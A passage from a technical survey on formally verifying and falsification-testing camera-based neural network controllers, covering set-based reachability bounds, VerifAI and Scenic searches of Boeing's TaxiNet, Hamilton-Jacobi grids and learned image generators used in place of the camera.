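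Verifying one step of the loop means computing a chain of sets. A cell of states leads to a set of images, then to sets of estimates, actions, and next states. Verifiers can compute every link except the one from states to images, which requires a formula for the camera map h that they don't have.

Rendering many images from the cell does not supply this link. Suppose a verifier tests the eight-pixel camera at p = 3, 4 and 5, where every pixel is purely black or white. If the network gives a wrong output for a row with a grey pixel, all three tests succeed, but the loop may still fail at p = 3.4. Adding tests leaves smaller gaps between the tested positions, but ruling out failures in those gaps requires a proof of how far the network's output may change between neighbouring tests. Such a proof would need a bound on how quickly the image changes with the state, which again depends on h.

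ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, 2024) and Geng, Li and colleagues each replace the camera with a learned model, which makes it possible to measure what happens in the rest of the loop. The results below hold for loops with such a model, not with a real camera.

### How boxes lose the ties between pixels

Suppose h is known, as it is for the eight-pixel camera, and the edge lies between p = 3 and p = 5. As p rises from 3 to 4, the fourth pixel goes from black to white while the fifth stays black. As p rises from 4 to 5, the fourth stays white while the fifth goes from black to white. So the fourth pixel minus the fifth is always between 0 and 1.

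A box records only that the fourth and fifth pixels each lie between 0 and 1, so it allows the fourth to be black while the fifth is white, and their difference can range from −1 to 1. If a neuron subtracts the fourth pixel from the fifth and applies a ReLU, its true output is always 0, but the box allows any output up to 1. A network could use such a neuron to detect an edge that runs the wrong way, and a verifier that uses boxes would have to account for the possibility that the neuron detects one in any image.

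The better descriptions retain this tie, but they still include pairs that the camera never produces. The valid pairs run from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and on to (1, 1). A zonotope with centre (1, 0.5) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) contains all of them and keeps the difference between the two pixels between 0 and 1. But a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so this one also contains (2, 1), where the fourth pixel is twice as bright as white. A star set can add inequalities that cut off this corner, leaving the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Even this triangle contains invalid pairs, such as two equally grey pixels.

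How much precision a box loses depends on the network. If a network estimates p by adding up all eight pixels, the sum is exactly p, and the box gives the correct range from 3 to 5. For edge detectors, which subtract neighbouring pixels from each other, the box gives a range that is much too wide.

### How the error grows from step to step

In an open-loop test, a loose bound on the output makes one proof fail, but in a closed loop it enlarges the set of states from which the next step starts.

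Give the eight-pixel camera a controller that moves the edge towards position 4 by half the estimated distance:

p ← p − ½(p̂ − 4)

The estimate p̂ is the sum of the pixels and is therefore always correct. The true distance from position 4 halves at every step. A verifier that stores p and p̂ as separate ranges gets a different result:

| Step | True range of p | Range computed with boxes |
|---|---|---|
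| 0 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 1 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 to 4.25 | 1.75 to 6.25 |
| 3 | 3.875 to 4.125 | 0.625 to 7.375 |
| 4 | 3.94 to 4.06 | −1.06 to 9.06 |

After four steps, the computed range extends beyond both ends of the camera's row, although the true edge is within a sixteenth of a pixel of its target. The bounds on the estimate are exact at every step. The error comes from pairing an edge at 5 with an estimate of 3. That pair cannot occur, because the picture of an edge at 5 yields the estimate 5.

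The computed range grows by half at each step. Starting with a range half as wide delays reaching any given width by fewer than two steps. At this rate, the range would become more than 600 million times as wide over the 50 images that the braking car takes while stopping.

When the controller reads the state directly, tools can prevent much of this. CROWN-Reach keeps the bounds on the action as linear functions of the network's inputs and combines them symbolically with the Taylor models of the motion. In the example, such a tool would retain the equality p̂ = p, simplify the update to ½p + 2, and find the correct range. With a camera in the loop, linear bounds on the action in terms of the state also have to account for h.

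A grid adds an error of its own, because each step marks whole cells. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured the effect on the taxiing aircraft in Katz and colleagues' version, with 128 × 128 cells. They changed only how often the controller acts:

| Controller actions per second | Share of cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

Running the controller faster makes the proof worse, although control engineers normally expect it to improve steering. If the cells cover the range of Katz and colleagues' training images, each is 17 centimetres wide and 0.47 degrees high. In the worked example of the aircraft at 4 metres and 5 degrees, the heading changes by about 5 degrees in a second, which takes it across eleven cells. In a hundredth of a second, it changes by only 0.05 degrees, so most states are still in the cell where they began. The verifier has to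 mark that cell again, and then treats the aircraft as if it could be anywhere inside. Repeated a hundred times a second, this allows an imaginary run in which the aircraft never turns back. Meanwhile, the offset can grow by up to a whole cell per step, because a few millimetres of drift are enough to touch the next cell.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reduce this error by replacing the controller in each cell with a linear formula and an error margin. The simulated controller can then act continuously, and they verify 84% of the cells. That figure depends on the margins being large enough. When they tried to prove that the margins were large enough, using α,β-CROWN and another verifier, nnenum, about 80% of the cells remained undecided. Most of those stayed undecided even after they raised α,β-CROWN's time limit to 12 hours. In the decided cells, a few counterexamples exceeded the margin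 by around 5%. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, but the proof attempts gave similar results.

They suspect that the form of the question was part of the problem, because it relates the network's output to its input, and the tools of 2024 accepted only separate conditions on each. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's input format gained a more expressive language in 2026, including linear constraints that the old one could not express, and that the tools could already handle most of the benchmarks written in it. No one has tested whether this makes the aircraft's cells easier to prove. Another remedy is to compute several steps together before rounding to cells, which makes each computation larger.

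### Measuring how much of the looseness comes from vision

Geng and colleagues compared the set descriptions on four simulated loops with 96 × 96 images: a car that brakes in CARLA, a cart that balances a pole, a car that climbs a hill and a pendulum. They followed each loop for 20 steps from ten small boxes of starting states and bounded the safety margin, which for the braking car measures both how close it comes to a collision and whether it stops near enough to the car ahead. A narrower interval for the margin means a tighter analysis. The averages for two of the loops were:

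| Method | Braking car: width | Braking car: seconds per box | Cart and pole: width | Cart and pole: seconds per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 1.960 | 0.13 | 0.695 | 0.07 |
| Linear bounds, mixed forward and backward | 0.624 | 1.85 | 0.013 | 0.81 |
| Linear bounds, backward only | 0.231 | 97.69 | 0.010 | 52.87 |
| Star sets | 0.205 | 149.29 | 0.010 | 893.65 |

The mixed method made twenty passes through a 9,216-pixel image in less than two seconds, so the size of these images did not prevent it from getting an answer. Getting a tight answer for the braking car took 50 to 80 times as long. For the cart, most of the extra time did little to tighten the answer.

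To find where the looseness arises, Geng and colleagues computed the reachable set in three ways. They first simulated 4,096 runs as a stand-in for the true set. Then they bounded the motion formally but took the range of actions from dense sampling, so that only the equations of motion added error. Finally, they bounded everything formally. The part from state to action, made up of the camera model and the controller network, accounted for an average of 67% to 78% of the excess over the simulated set, depending on the loop. Its share was 36% to 62% for the smallest starting boxes and 83% to 96% for the largest. A larger box produces a wider range of images, which loosens the bounds on the network. The measurement doesn't separate the pixels from the two networks around them, so it can't show how much of the excess a smaller image would remove.

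Small boxes give tighter bounds, but cutting the starting states into more cells helps only if the bounds are reasonably tight to begin with. For the cart and pole with all four state variables free, a verifier using boxes made about 133,000 attempts in 800 seconds and resolved none of the starting set. With linear bounds, it made about 14,500 attempts in the same time and left 27% unresolved. A better choice of where to cut reduced this to 8%.

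For the braking car, Geng and colleagues let brake strength and the car's basic deceleration vary along with distance and speed. The camera can't see the first two, but they affect where the car will be when the camera takes later pictures. The best method still left 56% of the starting set unresolved after 800 seconds.

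## Searching for failures over a simulator's semantic parameters

An engineer can use a simulator to run the loop from a chosen starting point and see whether it fails, even though the simulator can't supply all the images of a cell. The engineer then searches over a few parameters instead of millions of pixel values. Dreossi and colleagues developed this approach for the braking car and describe it as the first formal analysis of systems that use machine learning for perception.

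### Road images as points of a cube

They begin with a set X̃ of realistic images, which is a tiny part of pixel space, and a set A of semantic parameters. Two functions connect them:

- The abstraction map α takes an image in X̃ to its parameters in A.
- The concretisation map γ takes parameters in A to an image in X̃.

(These letters have nothing to do with the zonotope coefficients α or with Cheng and colleagues' probability γ.)

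In their example, X̃ contains pictures of a single car on a two-lane desert highway. Only the car's lateral position, its distance and the brightness vary. Each runs from 0 to 1, so A is a cube. The picture γ(0, 0, 0) is dark and shows the car close by on the left. In γ(1, 0, 0) the car is on the right instead, and in γ(1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away and in bright light. A distance coordinate of 1 means 200 metres, so a car 40 metres ahead has a distance coordinate of 0.2.

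The search starts from parameters and needs the corresponding picture, so it mostly uses γ, which in effect replaces the camera map h. The researchers defined the connection between parameters and pictures by hand for this example, but a simulator can also provide it.

The definition requires α to be injective, which means that no two images in X̃ have the same parameters. Anything the three coordinates leave out therefore has to stay fixed. For example, X̃ cannot contain images of both a red and a blue car at the same place in the same light, or two images that differ only in sensor noise.

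### Searching only where the camera matters

In the version of the braking car that Dreossi and colleagues analyse in most detail, a radar measures distances up to 30 metres. For obstacles further away, the car depends on a camera and a network that reports whether there is a vehicle ahead. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, and the requirement is that it never hits it. The search has five steps:

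1. Simulate the loop with a network that is always right. If the car crashes from some start even then, better vision would not help.
2. Simulate it with a network that is always wrong. If the car still stops in time, it does not need the camera from that start.
3. Take the starts that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty, where the outcome depends on what the network sees.
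4. Look for pictures that the network misreads, using only pictures that match starts in this region. This step tests the network by itself, without simulating the car.
5. Replay each misread picture in the full system and check whether the car crashes.

Steps 1 and 2 involve only two numbers, speed and distance, because neither imaginary network takes an image as input. Step 2 suits a detector because the only possible error about a vehicle that is present is to miss it, and a miss never makes the car brake sooner. The taxiing aircraft's network can make infinitely many different errors, and which one is most dangerous depends on where the aircraft is. Step 2 is optional, however. Without it, the region of uncertainty is every starting state that is safe with perfect perception.

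For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues drew 1,000 pictures from points spread evenly over the cube and recorded whether the network found the car in each one. They interpolated between these results to get a simple function that predicts the network's output anywhere in the cube. On 300 random pictures, the function's predictions were wrong 26 times for AlexNet (an error rate of 0.0867) and 52 times for Inception-v3 (0.1733). Both image classifiers are now long out of date. The error rates measure how well the function approximates each network, not how well the network detects cars. Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars, although its outputs were harder to predict.

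The interpolated function showed that AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road when the picture was dark. The researchers therefore started the car at 25 mph and 40 metres with the picture γ(0.5, 0.2, 0.2), and it crashed. It also crashed from 27 mph and 45 metres, but moving the other vehicle from the middle of the road to the right-hand side, with speed and distance unchanged, prevented this crash. From 25 mph and 45 metres, the car stopped in time even though AlexNet misread the picture.

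For Inception-v3, the samples included a single misclassified picture surrounded by pictures that the network classified correctly. The car in the misclassified picture was 4.88 metres away. The system does not use the camera at that distance, so the error did not affect braking.

### VerifAI and the taxiing aircraft

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) turned the approach into a general toolkit. The user provides a simulator, the system under test, a requirement and a description of the scenes to try. The description is often a program in Scenic, a language that combines random choices with constraints. For example, a Scenic program can place one car anywhere along the middle of a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it. VerifAI picks a setting, the simulator runs the loop, and a monitor computes a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative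 if it doesn't. A score close to zero means the run only just passed or failed.

In one test, a car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search varied the vehicle's colour, among other things, and found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car changed lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle.

VerifAI offers two kinds of sampler. Passive samplers, such as random sampling and the Halton sequence, choose settings without using earlier results. The Halton sequence fills a range evenly by placing later points in the gaps left by earlier ones. Between 0 and 1, for example, it can begin with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8. Active samplers use the scores of earlier runs to choose the next settings.

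In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to test Boeing's TaxiNet in the X-Plane simulator. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

The researchers varied six semantic parameters: the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway, its heading, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 2,000 metres down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course, between 6 am and 6 pm. Boeing required it to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times, a much stricter limit than the 8 and 10 metres in other versions. Because many runs started more than 1.5 metres out, the researchers relaxed the requirement so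 that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failing runs with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so the steering law had not caused the failures.

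Plotting the scores against each parameter revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

A third, less obvious problem appeared on cloudless days. The system worked well at noon but poorly between 2 and 3 pm, although the pictures were still bright. The researchers compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was responsible, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

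The team then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before, but drawn from the Scenic program:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes from the Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Scenes mostly from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

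Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but did not fix the problem at the crossing. The version in the last row rarely left the runway there, but it still tended to stray several metres from the line. It also did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

Adding failures to an existing training set did not always help. When Fremont and colleagues enlarged the random set by 20% with more random scenes, the success rate rose from 82% to 85%, but adding the same number of images from the crossing instead lowered it to 73%. They also note that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

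All the failures in this study occurred in the X-Plane simulator. Another industrial case study, listed on the research group's website, BerkeleyLearnVerify, addresses whether simulated failures recur on a real track.

### Computing the unsafe starts on a grid

Testing each start separately repeats work, because runs from different starts pass through many of the same states and the simulator renders nearly the same images each time. Chakraborty and Bansal's Hamilton-Jacobi method avoids this because it needs only one image and one action for each grid state. It also treats the controller as a black box, so it requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

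For the three-variable version of the taxiing aircraft, the grid covers 150 metres of runway. Drawing the pictures, computing the safety margins and isolating the failures took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a separate run from each grid state, at about 6 seconds per run, would take an estimated 67.5 days.

A painted strip at the side of the runway caused one of the failures. When the aircraft started from certain positions on the right, the network mistook the strip for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on the runway. A random search needed 145 runs on average to find this failure once.

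Repeating the computation for 9 pm showed that the aircraft was now safe from some of these starts, because the network could no longer detect the strip. Near the left edge, darkness hid the centreline, so the aircraft was safe only in the morning. The unsafe region was also larger to the right of the centreline than to the left. The camera is on the right wing, so it captures less of the runway from that side.

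The second system was a wheeled robot that navigates an office using a camera. It has five state variables. Analysing a grid of about 24 million points took 6.5 days, 6 of which were spent rendering images and running the network. Simulating each point separately would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. The robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow, ignored a glass door and in one place steered into a wall. Recolouring that wall in the image corrected its route.

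This method saves time because each state has only one picture, but that is true only while the surrounding conditions are fixed. Morning and night each required a separate set of pictures. For the aircraft, covering ten settings for each of three weather parameters would take 1,000 computations of 6.5 hours each, or about nine months on the same machine.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses the same method to find failures of camera-based controllers. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) deals with controllers that have uncertain state information. It explains that the classical equations assume the controller has the true state, and it replaces the closed loop with a different abstraction.

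### What lies between the samples

None of these searches proves anything about the settings between those it tries. For the taxiing aircraft, 4,000 runs give sparse coverage, since a grid with only four values for each of the six parameters has 4,096 points. Suppose TaxiNet failed only when it started within one particular metre of the runway during one particular hour of the day. A random run would have a 1 in 24,000 chance of hitting that combination, and 4,000 runs would miss it about 85% of the time.

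A grid search over semantic parameters quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 20 parameters takes 10^20 runs. If 1,000 simulators each completed a run every second, they would need about three billion years. Even then, a failure could lie between two of the values tested.

Random sampling is much better at estimating how often a system fails. Its accuracy depends on the number of runs rather than the number of parameters. With 4,000 runs, the true success rate of the original TaxiNet is probably within 1.5 percentage points of 55.2%, if scenes occur with the frequencies in the Scenic program. It rains a third of the time in that program, for example, so the rate could be different at a drier airport.

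Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs. If a system completes N random runs without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would therefore take about three million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is almost three years of simulated taxiing, and any change to the network would mean starting again.

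*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi et al., 2026) reduces the amount of simulation needed by reusing runs. Its extension of VerifAI simulates short pieces of road separately, such as a straight stretch or an intersection, and combines the results into estimates for longer routes. A car may enter the intersection faster after a straight road than it did in the separate runs, so the method gives more weight to intersection runs whose starting states are typical of cars leaving the straight.

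Suppose half the separate runs start fast and fail 30% of the time, while the other half start slowly and fail 10% of the time. The unweighted failure rate is 20%. If 80% of the cars arrive fast, the weighted estimate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller in the simulator MetaDrive on seven routes and four requirements, with 1,000 runs for each piece of road. For the requirement not to drive slowly for too long, the estimates differed from those of full simulations by at most 5.4 percentage points. The largest difference for any requirement, 11.6 points, arose where the states at the end of one piece poorly matched those at the start of the next, because weighting cannot make up for starting states that hardly occur in the separate runs.

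### Steering the search towards failures

Active samplers concentrate their runs where failures seem likely. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler starts with the probabilities in the Scenic program and repeatedly shifts them towards settings with bad scores. Fremont and colleagues applied it to the version of TaxiNet they had retrained on random scenes. After about 1,200 runs, it put 79% of the starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, compared with 10% in the original program. Another 16% were between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, 5% were in the first 200 metres, and about 1% were everywhere else. The network performed worst in these three regions, which the sampler found without anyone specifying them. But a new failure in the middle of the runway would now be much harder to find than with random sampling.

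*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this kind of steering works. A rare failure often requires both a dangerous situation, with probability δ, and a bad outcome within that situation, with probability ε. Random sampling then needs on the order of 1/(δε) runs to find one failure, or 10,000 runs if both probabilities are 1%.

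The method starts with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates examples by gradually removing noise. Here, each example is a situation and the run that follows from it. The method then multiplies each example's probability by e^(βS), where S is a score that should be high for failures and β sets how strongly the score counts, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one example in 10,000 fails, S is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, and β is 9.2, each failure becomes about 10,000 times as likely relative to the other examples. Roughly half of the generated examples are then failures.

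The formula makes failures more common only if they score higher than harmless runs, and it makes them rarer if they score lower. In practice, the score comes from simulations of the system under test, so it is least reliable where few have been run. For TaxiNet, the aircraft's distance from the centreline is a useful score because it rises gradually before a run fails. An isolated misreading, such as the one in Inception-v3, may give no such warning.

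The choice of search tool also matters less when failures are common. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving agents in 227 Scenic scenarios with a multi-armed bandit sampler, which divides its runs between settings that have already caused violations and settings it has rarely tried. With 30 runs per scenario, between 76.6% and 99.3% of the runs broke at least one rule, depending on the agent and the type of scenario. These figures are not crash rates, because the rules cover lane centring as well as collisions, and they are high as much because the rules are strict as because of the search.

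Commercial driving software fails far less often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two adaptive methods to it, including the adaptive stress testing that Julian and colleagues used on the taxiing aircraft. It then reduces the failures to a few patterns, called eigenfailures, which also cause collisions in similar scenarios. The search can still overfit to the scenarios used in training, and it can keep producing the same kind of failure, a problem called mode collapse.

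A search that finds the same crash a thousand times has a perfect failure rate, so counting failures doesn't reveal mode collapse. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore also measures density, which is how closely the generated failures match the common ones, and coverage, which is how much of the full variety of failures they include. Both require an estimate of the true distribution of failures, which is hard to obtain when failures are rare.

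A sampler that looks only for bad scores may also drift towards scenes that would never occur. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls the balance between exposing failures and keeping scenarios plausible the central challenge of such methods. Semantic parameters help because every setting produces a coherent picture, but they still allow unlikely combinations, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. Fremont and colleagues had to exclude such combinations in their Scenic program.

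Shortening each run also lets engineers search more settings. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) replaces a full drone simulation with a simplified model that keeps only the behaviour relevant to one requirement. This cuts a run from over 24 seconds to less than half a second, so an engineer can try about 50 times as many settings in the same time. But when testing every combination of 20 parameters, that increase is too small to go from ten values per parameter to thirteen. These experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern driving planners and benchmark controllers, so it is still unclear how much the newer methods help with networks that read camera images.

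Dreossi and colleagues suggest how their five steps could lead to a proof. Instead of relying on samples, a verifier would first have to prove which starting conditions are safe with perfect perception and which are safe with always-wrong perception. It would then have to cover the whole region of uncertainty, including every picture that γ produces from it. A simulator's renderer is far too complicated for a verifier to analyse like this, so γ would have to be a simpler function that the verifier can apply to a whole box of parameters at once.

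## Replacing the camera with a learned image generator

Katz and colleagues obtained such a function by training a neural network to draw the camera's images. This network, the image generator g, takes a state s and a latent vector z, which is a short list of extra numbers, and returns an image g(s, z). (It is unrelated to the generators of a zonotope.)

The generator also defines which images belong to a state. Nobody can formalise a requirement on every possible image of a car 5 metres ahead, so Cai and colleagues replace it with a requirement on every image that one particular generator can produce for that distance. This requirement is an exact mathematical statement, but it applies to the generator's images, not the camera's.

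### Training the generator

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from the X-Plane 11 simulator along 200 metres of runway and recorded the aircraft's offset and heading for each. They used this data to train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network D estimates the probability that an image came from the training set. The cGAN is "conditional" because both networks also receive the offset and heading, so the discriminator can reject a realistic image that shows the wrong offset.

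In the standard form of this training, the discriminator tries to raise the following quantity and the generator tries to lower it:

average of log D(x, s) over training images + average of log(1 − D(g(s, z), s)) over generated images

If the discriminator gives training images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the sum is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2) ≈ −0.33. If it can't distinguish them and gives 0.5 to both, the sum falls to about −1.39.

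The generator needs a latent vector because the same offset and heading can produce different images. For example, the painted dashes of the centreline appear in different places as the aircraft rolls forward, and the generator has no input for position along the runway. Katz and colleagues gave it two latent variables, each between −1 and 1, to account for such differences. These variables stand in for the surrounding conditions ξ, but they have no preassigned meaning, and training determines what each one changes in the image.

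Two simplifications made the verification manageable. The first was to shrink the images. According to ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, the original colour images measured 200 × 360 pixels, so reducing them to 8 × 16 in greyscale cut the number of values per image from 216,000 to 128. Small networks are enough to read and generate images this small.

The second simplification was to replace the cGAN's original convolutional generator. Katz and colleagues trained a smaller, fully connected ReLU network to reproduce its images, a technique called distillation. The verifier analyses only this copy of the generator. The copy and the perception network are joined into a single network, which has seven layers according to ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues and eight according to Cai and colleagues.

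The 2021 proof therefore applies to a controller whose input is 128 numbers. Downsampling is a legitimate part of the design if the aircraft shrinks its camera images in the same way before the network processes them. But the generator is only partly responsible for making the problem small, because downsampling had already removed more than 99.9% of the values.

### One network with four inputs

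The joined network has four inputs: the offset, the heading and the two latents. It computes an image of 128 values in a middle layer and returns the estimates p̂ and θ̂. Since the steering law is a weighted sum of these estimates, a verifier can treat it as a final layer that outputs the steering angle φ.

The grid of 16,384 cells covers only the offset and the heading, with 128 bins each. If all four inputs were binned this way, the grid would have 128⁴ cells, or about 268 million. The latents don't need bins because no equation of motion relates their values from one step to the next. For each cell, the verifier covers every value of both latents and lets them change freely between images, so the proof also includes runs in which the centreline dashes jump about from second to second.

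The number of pixels no longer affects the size of the grid. Halving the range of each of the four inputs gives 16 pieces, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 pixels. The middle layer still affects the bounds, because a verifier that propagates a box of inputs through the network can lose the dependencies between pixels at that layer.

The eight-pixel camera shows both effects. Two ReLUs per pixel are enough to draw its images exactly. The value of pixel i is

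1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − i + 1))

For an edge at p = 3.4, the fourth pixel is 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.4) = 0.4, as it should be. Suppose the perception network contains the neuron from the earlier example, which subtracts the fourth pixel from the fifth. For p between 3 and 5, its true output is always 0, but box bounds allow it to reach 1.

The verifier then splits the range of p at 4. When p is between 3 and 4, the fifth pixel is 0, so subtracting the fourth pixel from it cannot give a positive number. When p is between 4 and 5, the fourth pixel is 1 and the fifth cannot exceed it, so the difference still cannot be positive. The neuron's upper bound is therefore 0 in both halves. One split in the semantic parameter removes the false alarm because that parameter determines every pixel.

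### From a cell to its next cells

Branch and bound, the method that gives the range of steering angles in each cell, uses repeated cutting of this kind. To find the largest angle, the verifier first runs the network on some points in the cell. Suppose the largest angle it finds is −4.9°, while the upper bound for the whole cell is −4.0°. The verifier then splits the inputs. If the upper bound for one half is −4.95°, the verifier discards that half because it cannot contain an angle larger than −4.9°. It keeps splitting the rest until the upper bound is close enough to the largest angle found. It finds the smallest angle in the same way.

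The method uses the ranges of offset, heading and steering angle to compute where the aircraft can be a second later, and marks every cell that overlaps this region. This step adds its own error. In Cai and colleagues' rerun of the experiment, the grid covers offsets from −11 to 11 m and headings from −30° to 30°. The aircraft from the earlier example, which started at 4 m and 5°, is in the cell spanning 3.95 to 4.13 m and 4.69° to 5.16°. If the network estimated every state correctly, the steering angle in this cell would lie between −5.32° and −4.99°.

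The method calculates the lowest heading after one second by combining the lowest starting heading with the lowest steering angle, which gives −0.65°. Combining the two highest values gives the highest heading, 0.16°. But neither combination can occur, because the controller issues the lowest steering angle when the offset and heading are highest. The true range of −0.44° to −0.05° fits in one row of the grid, but the computed range overlaps three. Since the offset can fall in either of two columns, the method marks six next cells when two would be enough.

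Cai and colleagues call this the one-step error. For their example cell, the 2021 method marks 18 next cells, and a method that preserves the link between state and steering angle marks 13. Both counts are higher than in the example above, where the estimates are exact and no latents vary.

### Two proofs from one list

The verifier now has a list of next cells for each of the 16,384 cells, and both requirements can be checked with it. For the requirement to stay on the runway, each cell c gets a value F(c). (This F is unrelated to the rate F(s) in the equation of motion.) F(c) is 1 if the cell contains an unsafe state. For every other cell,

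F(c) = max F(c′), taken over all next cells c′

Taking the maximum accounts for the worst case, since one dangerous next cell is enough to make F(c) equal to 1. The computation starts with 1 in the unsafe cells and 0 everywhere else, then applies the rule until nothing changes. Each round except the last turns at least one 0 into a 1, so there are at most 16,384 rounds.

Suppose cell A leads to B or C, B leads only back to itself, and C leads to an unsafe cell. In the first round F(C) becomes 1, and in the second F(A) becomes 1. F(B) remains 0. Because B's only successor is itself, the rule would also hold if F(B) were 1, so the computation has to start from 0. Cells that still have the value 0 at the end are proved safe, however long the aircraft rolls. The result is inconclusive for cells with the value 1.

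Katz and colleagues proved in this way that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states. In ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues' rerun, the verified region includes every offset on the runway, as long as the heading error is small enough. Some other starts cannot be verified because the aircraft would leave the runway even if the network estimated its state perfectly. For example, an aircraft at an offset of 9.5 metres and pointing 30° outward would be 11.2 metres out a second later.

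For the second requirement, that the aircraft moves towards the centre, the computation runs forwards. It begins with all cells within 10 metres and 10 degrees, replaces them with their next cells, and repeats this for each second of taxiing. After 16 seconds, the set had shrunk to a small region around the centreline and no longer changed. A set that this step leaves unchanged is called invariant, and an aircraft that enters it stays there.

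Later papers give other times for the same starting set. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report 20 seconds for both the original and their own version, and Cai and colleagues report 22 seconds for theirs. In Cai and colleagues' rerun, the final set contains 661 cells, or 4% of the grid. A tighter analysis of the same loop ended with 240 cells, so at least 421 of the 661 are cells the aircraft cannot stay in or keep returning to indefinitely.

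The second proof doesn't imply the first. With perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts at 10 metres and points 10° outward drifts to about 10.4 metres before it turns back. It has then left the runway, but it still reaches the centre, so it satisfies the second requirement.

### Images the generator cannot draw

The generator's images contained artefacts near the ends of the latent range. Katz and colleagues therefore ran the verification with both latents between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, which keeps 64% of the original square of latent values. This removes some unrealistic images from the verification, but it could also remove realistic ones. A successful proof would not show whether it had, because removing images can only make the requirement easier to satisfy. In the extreme case, an analyst could fix both latents at 0 and verify one image per state.

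To check for missing images, Katz and colleagues introduced a recall measure. For each training image x, it gives the distance to the nearest image the generator can produce:

r(x) = min ‖x − g(s, z)‖, taken over the generator's permitted inputs

A small r(x) means the generator can produce an image close to x. In research on generative models, recall describes how much of the variety in real images a model covers, while precision describes how realistic its images are. Suppose the white part of the eight-pixel camera's wall appears at a brightness of 0.7 in the evening, but the generator above always produces it at 1. All the generator's images are valid, so its precision is perfect. But for an evening image with the edge at p = 3, every image the generator can produce differs from it by at least 0.3 in some pixel. A proof that uses this generator therefore can't reveal the perception network's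 failures on evening images.

Low recall is the more serious fault for safety, because images the generator misses can allow a proof to succeed when it shouldn't, while unrealistic images can cause it to fail unnecessarily.

The measure showed that one generator didn't reproduce the dashes of the runway's centreline. Its images looked like a runway, but none closely matched the training images with visible dashes. Such markings can affect safety, as Fremont and colleagues found when TaxiNet failed at the runway crossing.

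*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023; LVM stands for latent variable model) describes the same danger for generative models in general. If the model can't generate variations in an attribute, verification may wrongly suggest that the attribute doesn't affect the network's output. The recall measure can reveal this gap only if the attribute appears in the images used to compute it.

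Finding the nearest image requires searching the generator's inputs. An ordinary search may stop at an image that isn't the nearest and so overestimate the distance. Because the distilled generator is a small ReLU network with four inputs, branch and bound can find the minimum distance to within a chosen tolerance.

### Generators taken from autoencoders

A cGAN is one of several ways to obtain a generator. Another is to train an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a few latent numbers and whose decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also adds noise to the latents during training and keeps them close to a simple distribution, so that nearby latents give similar images. After training, the decoder alone can serve as a generator.

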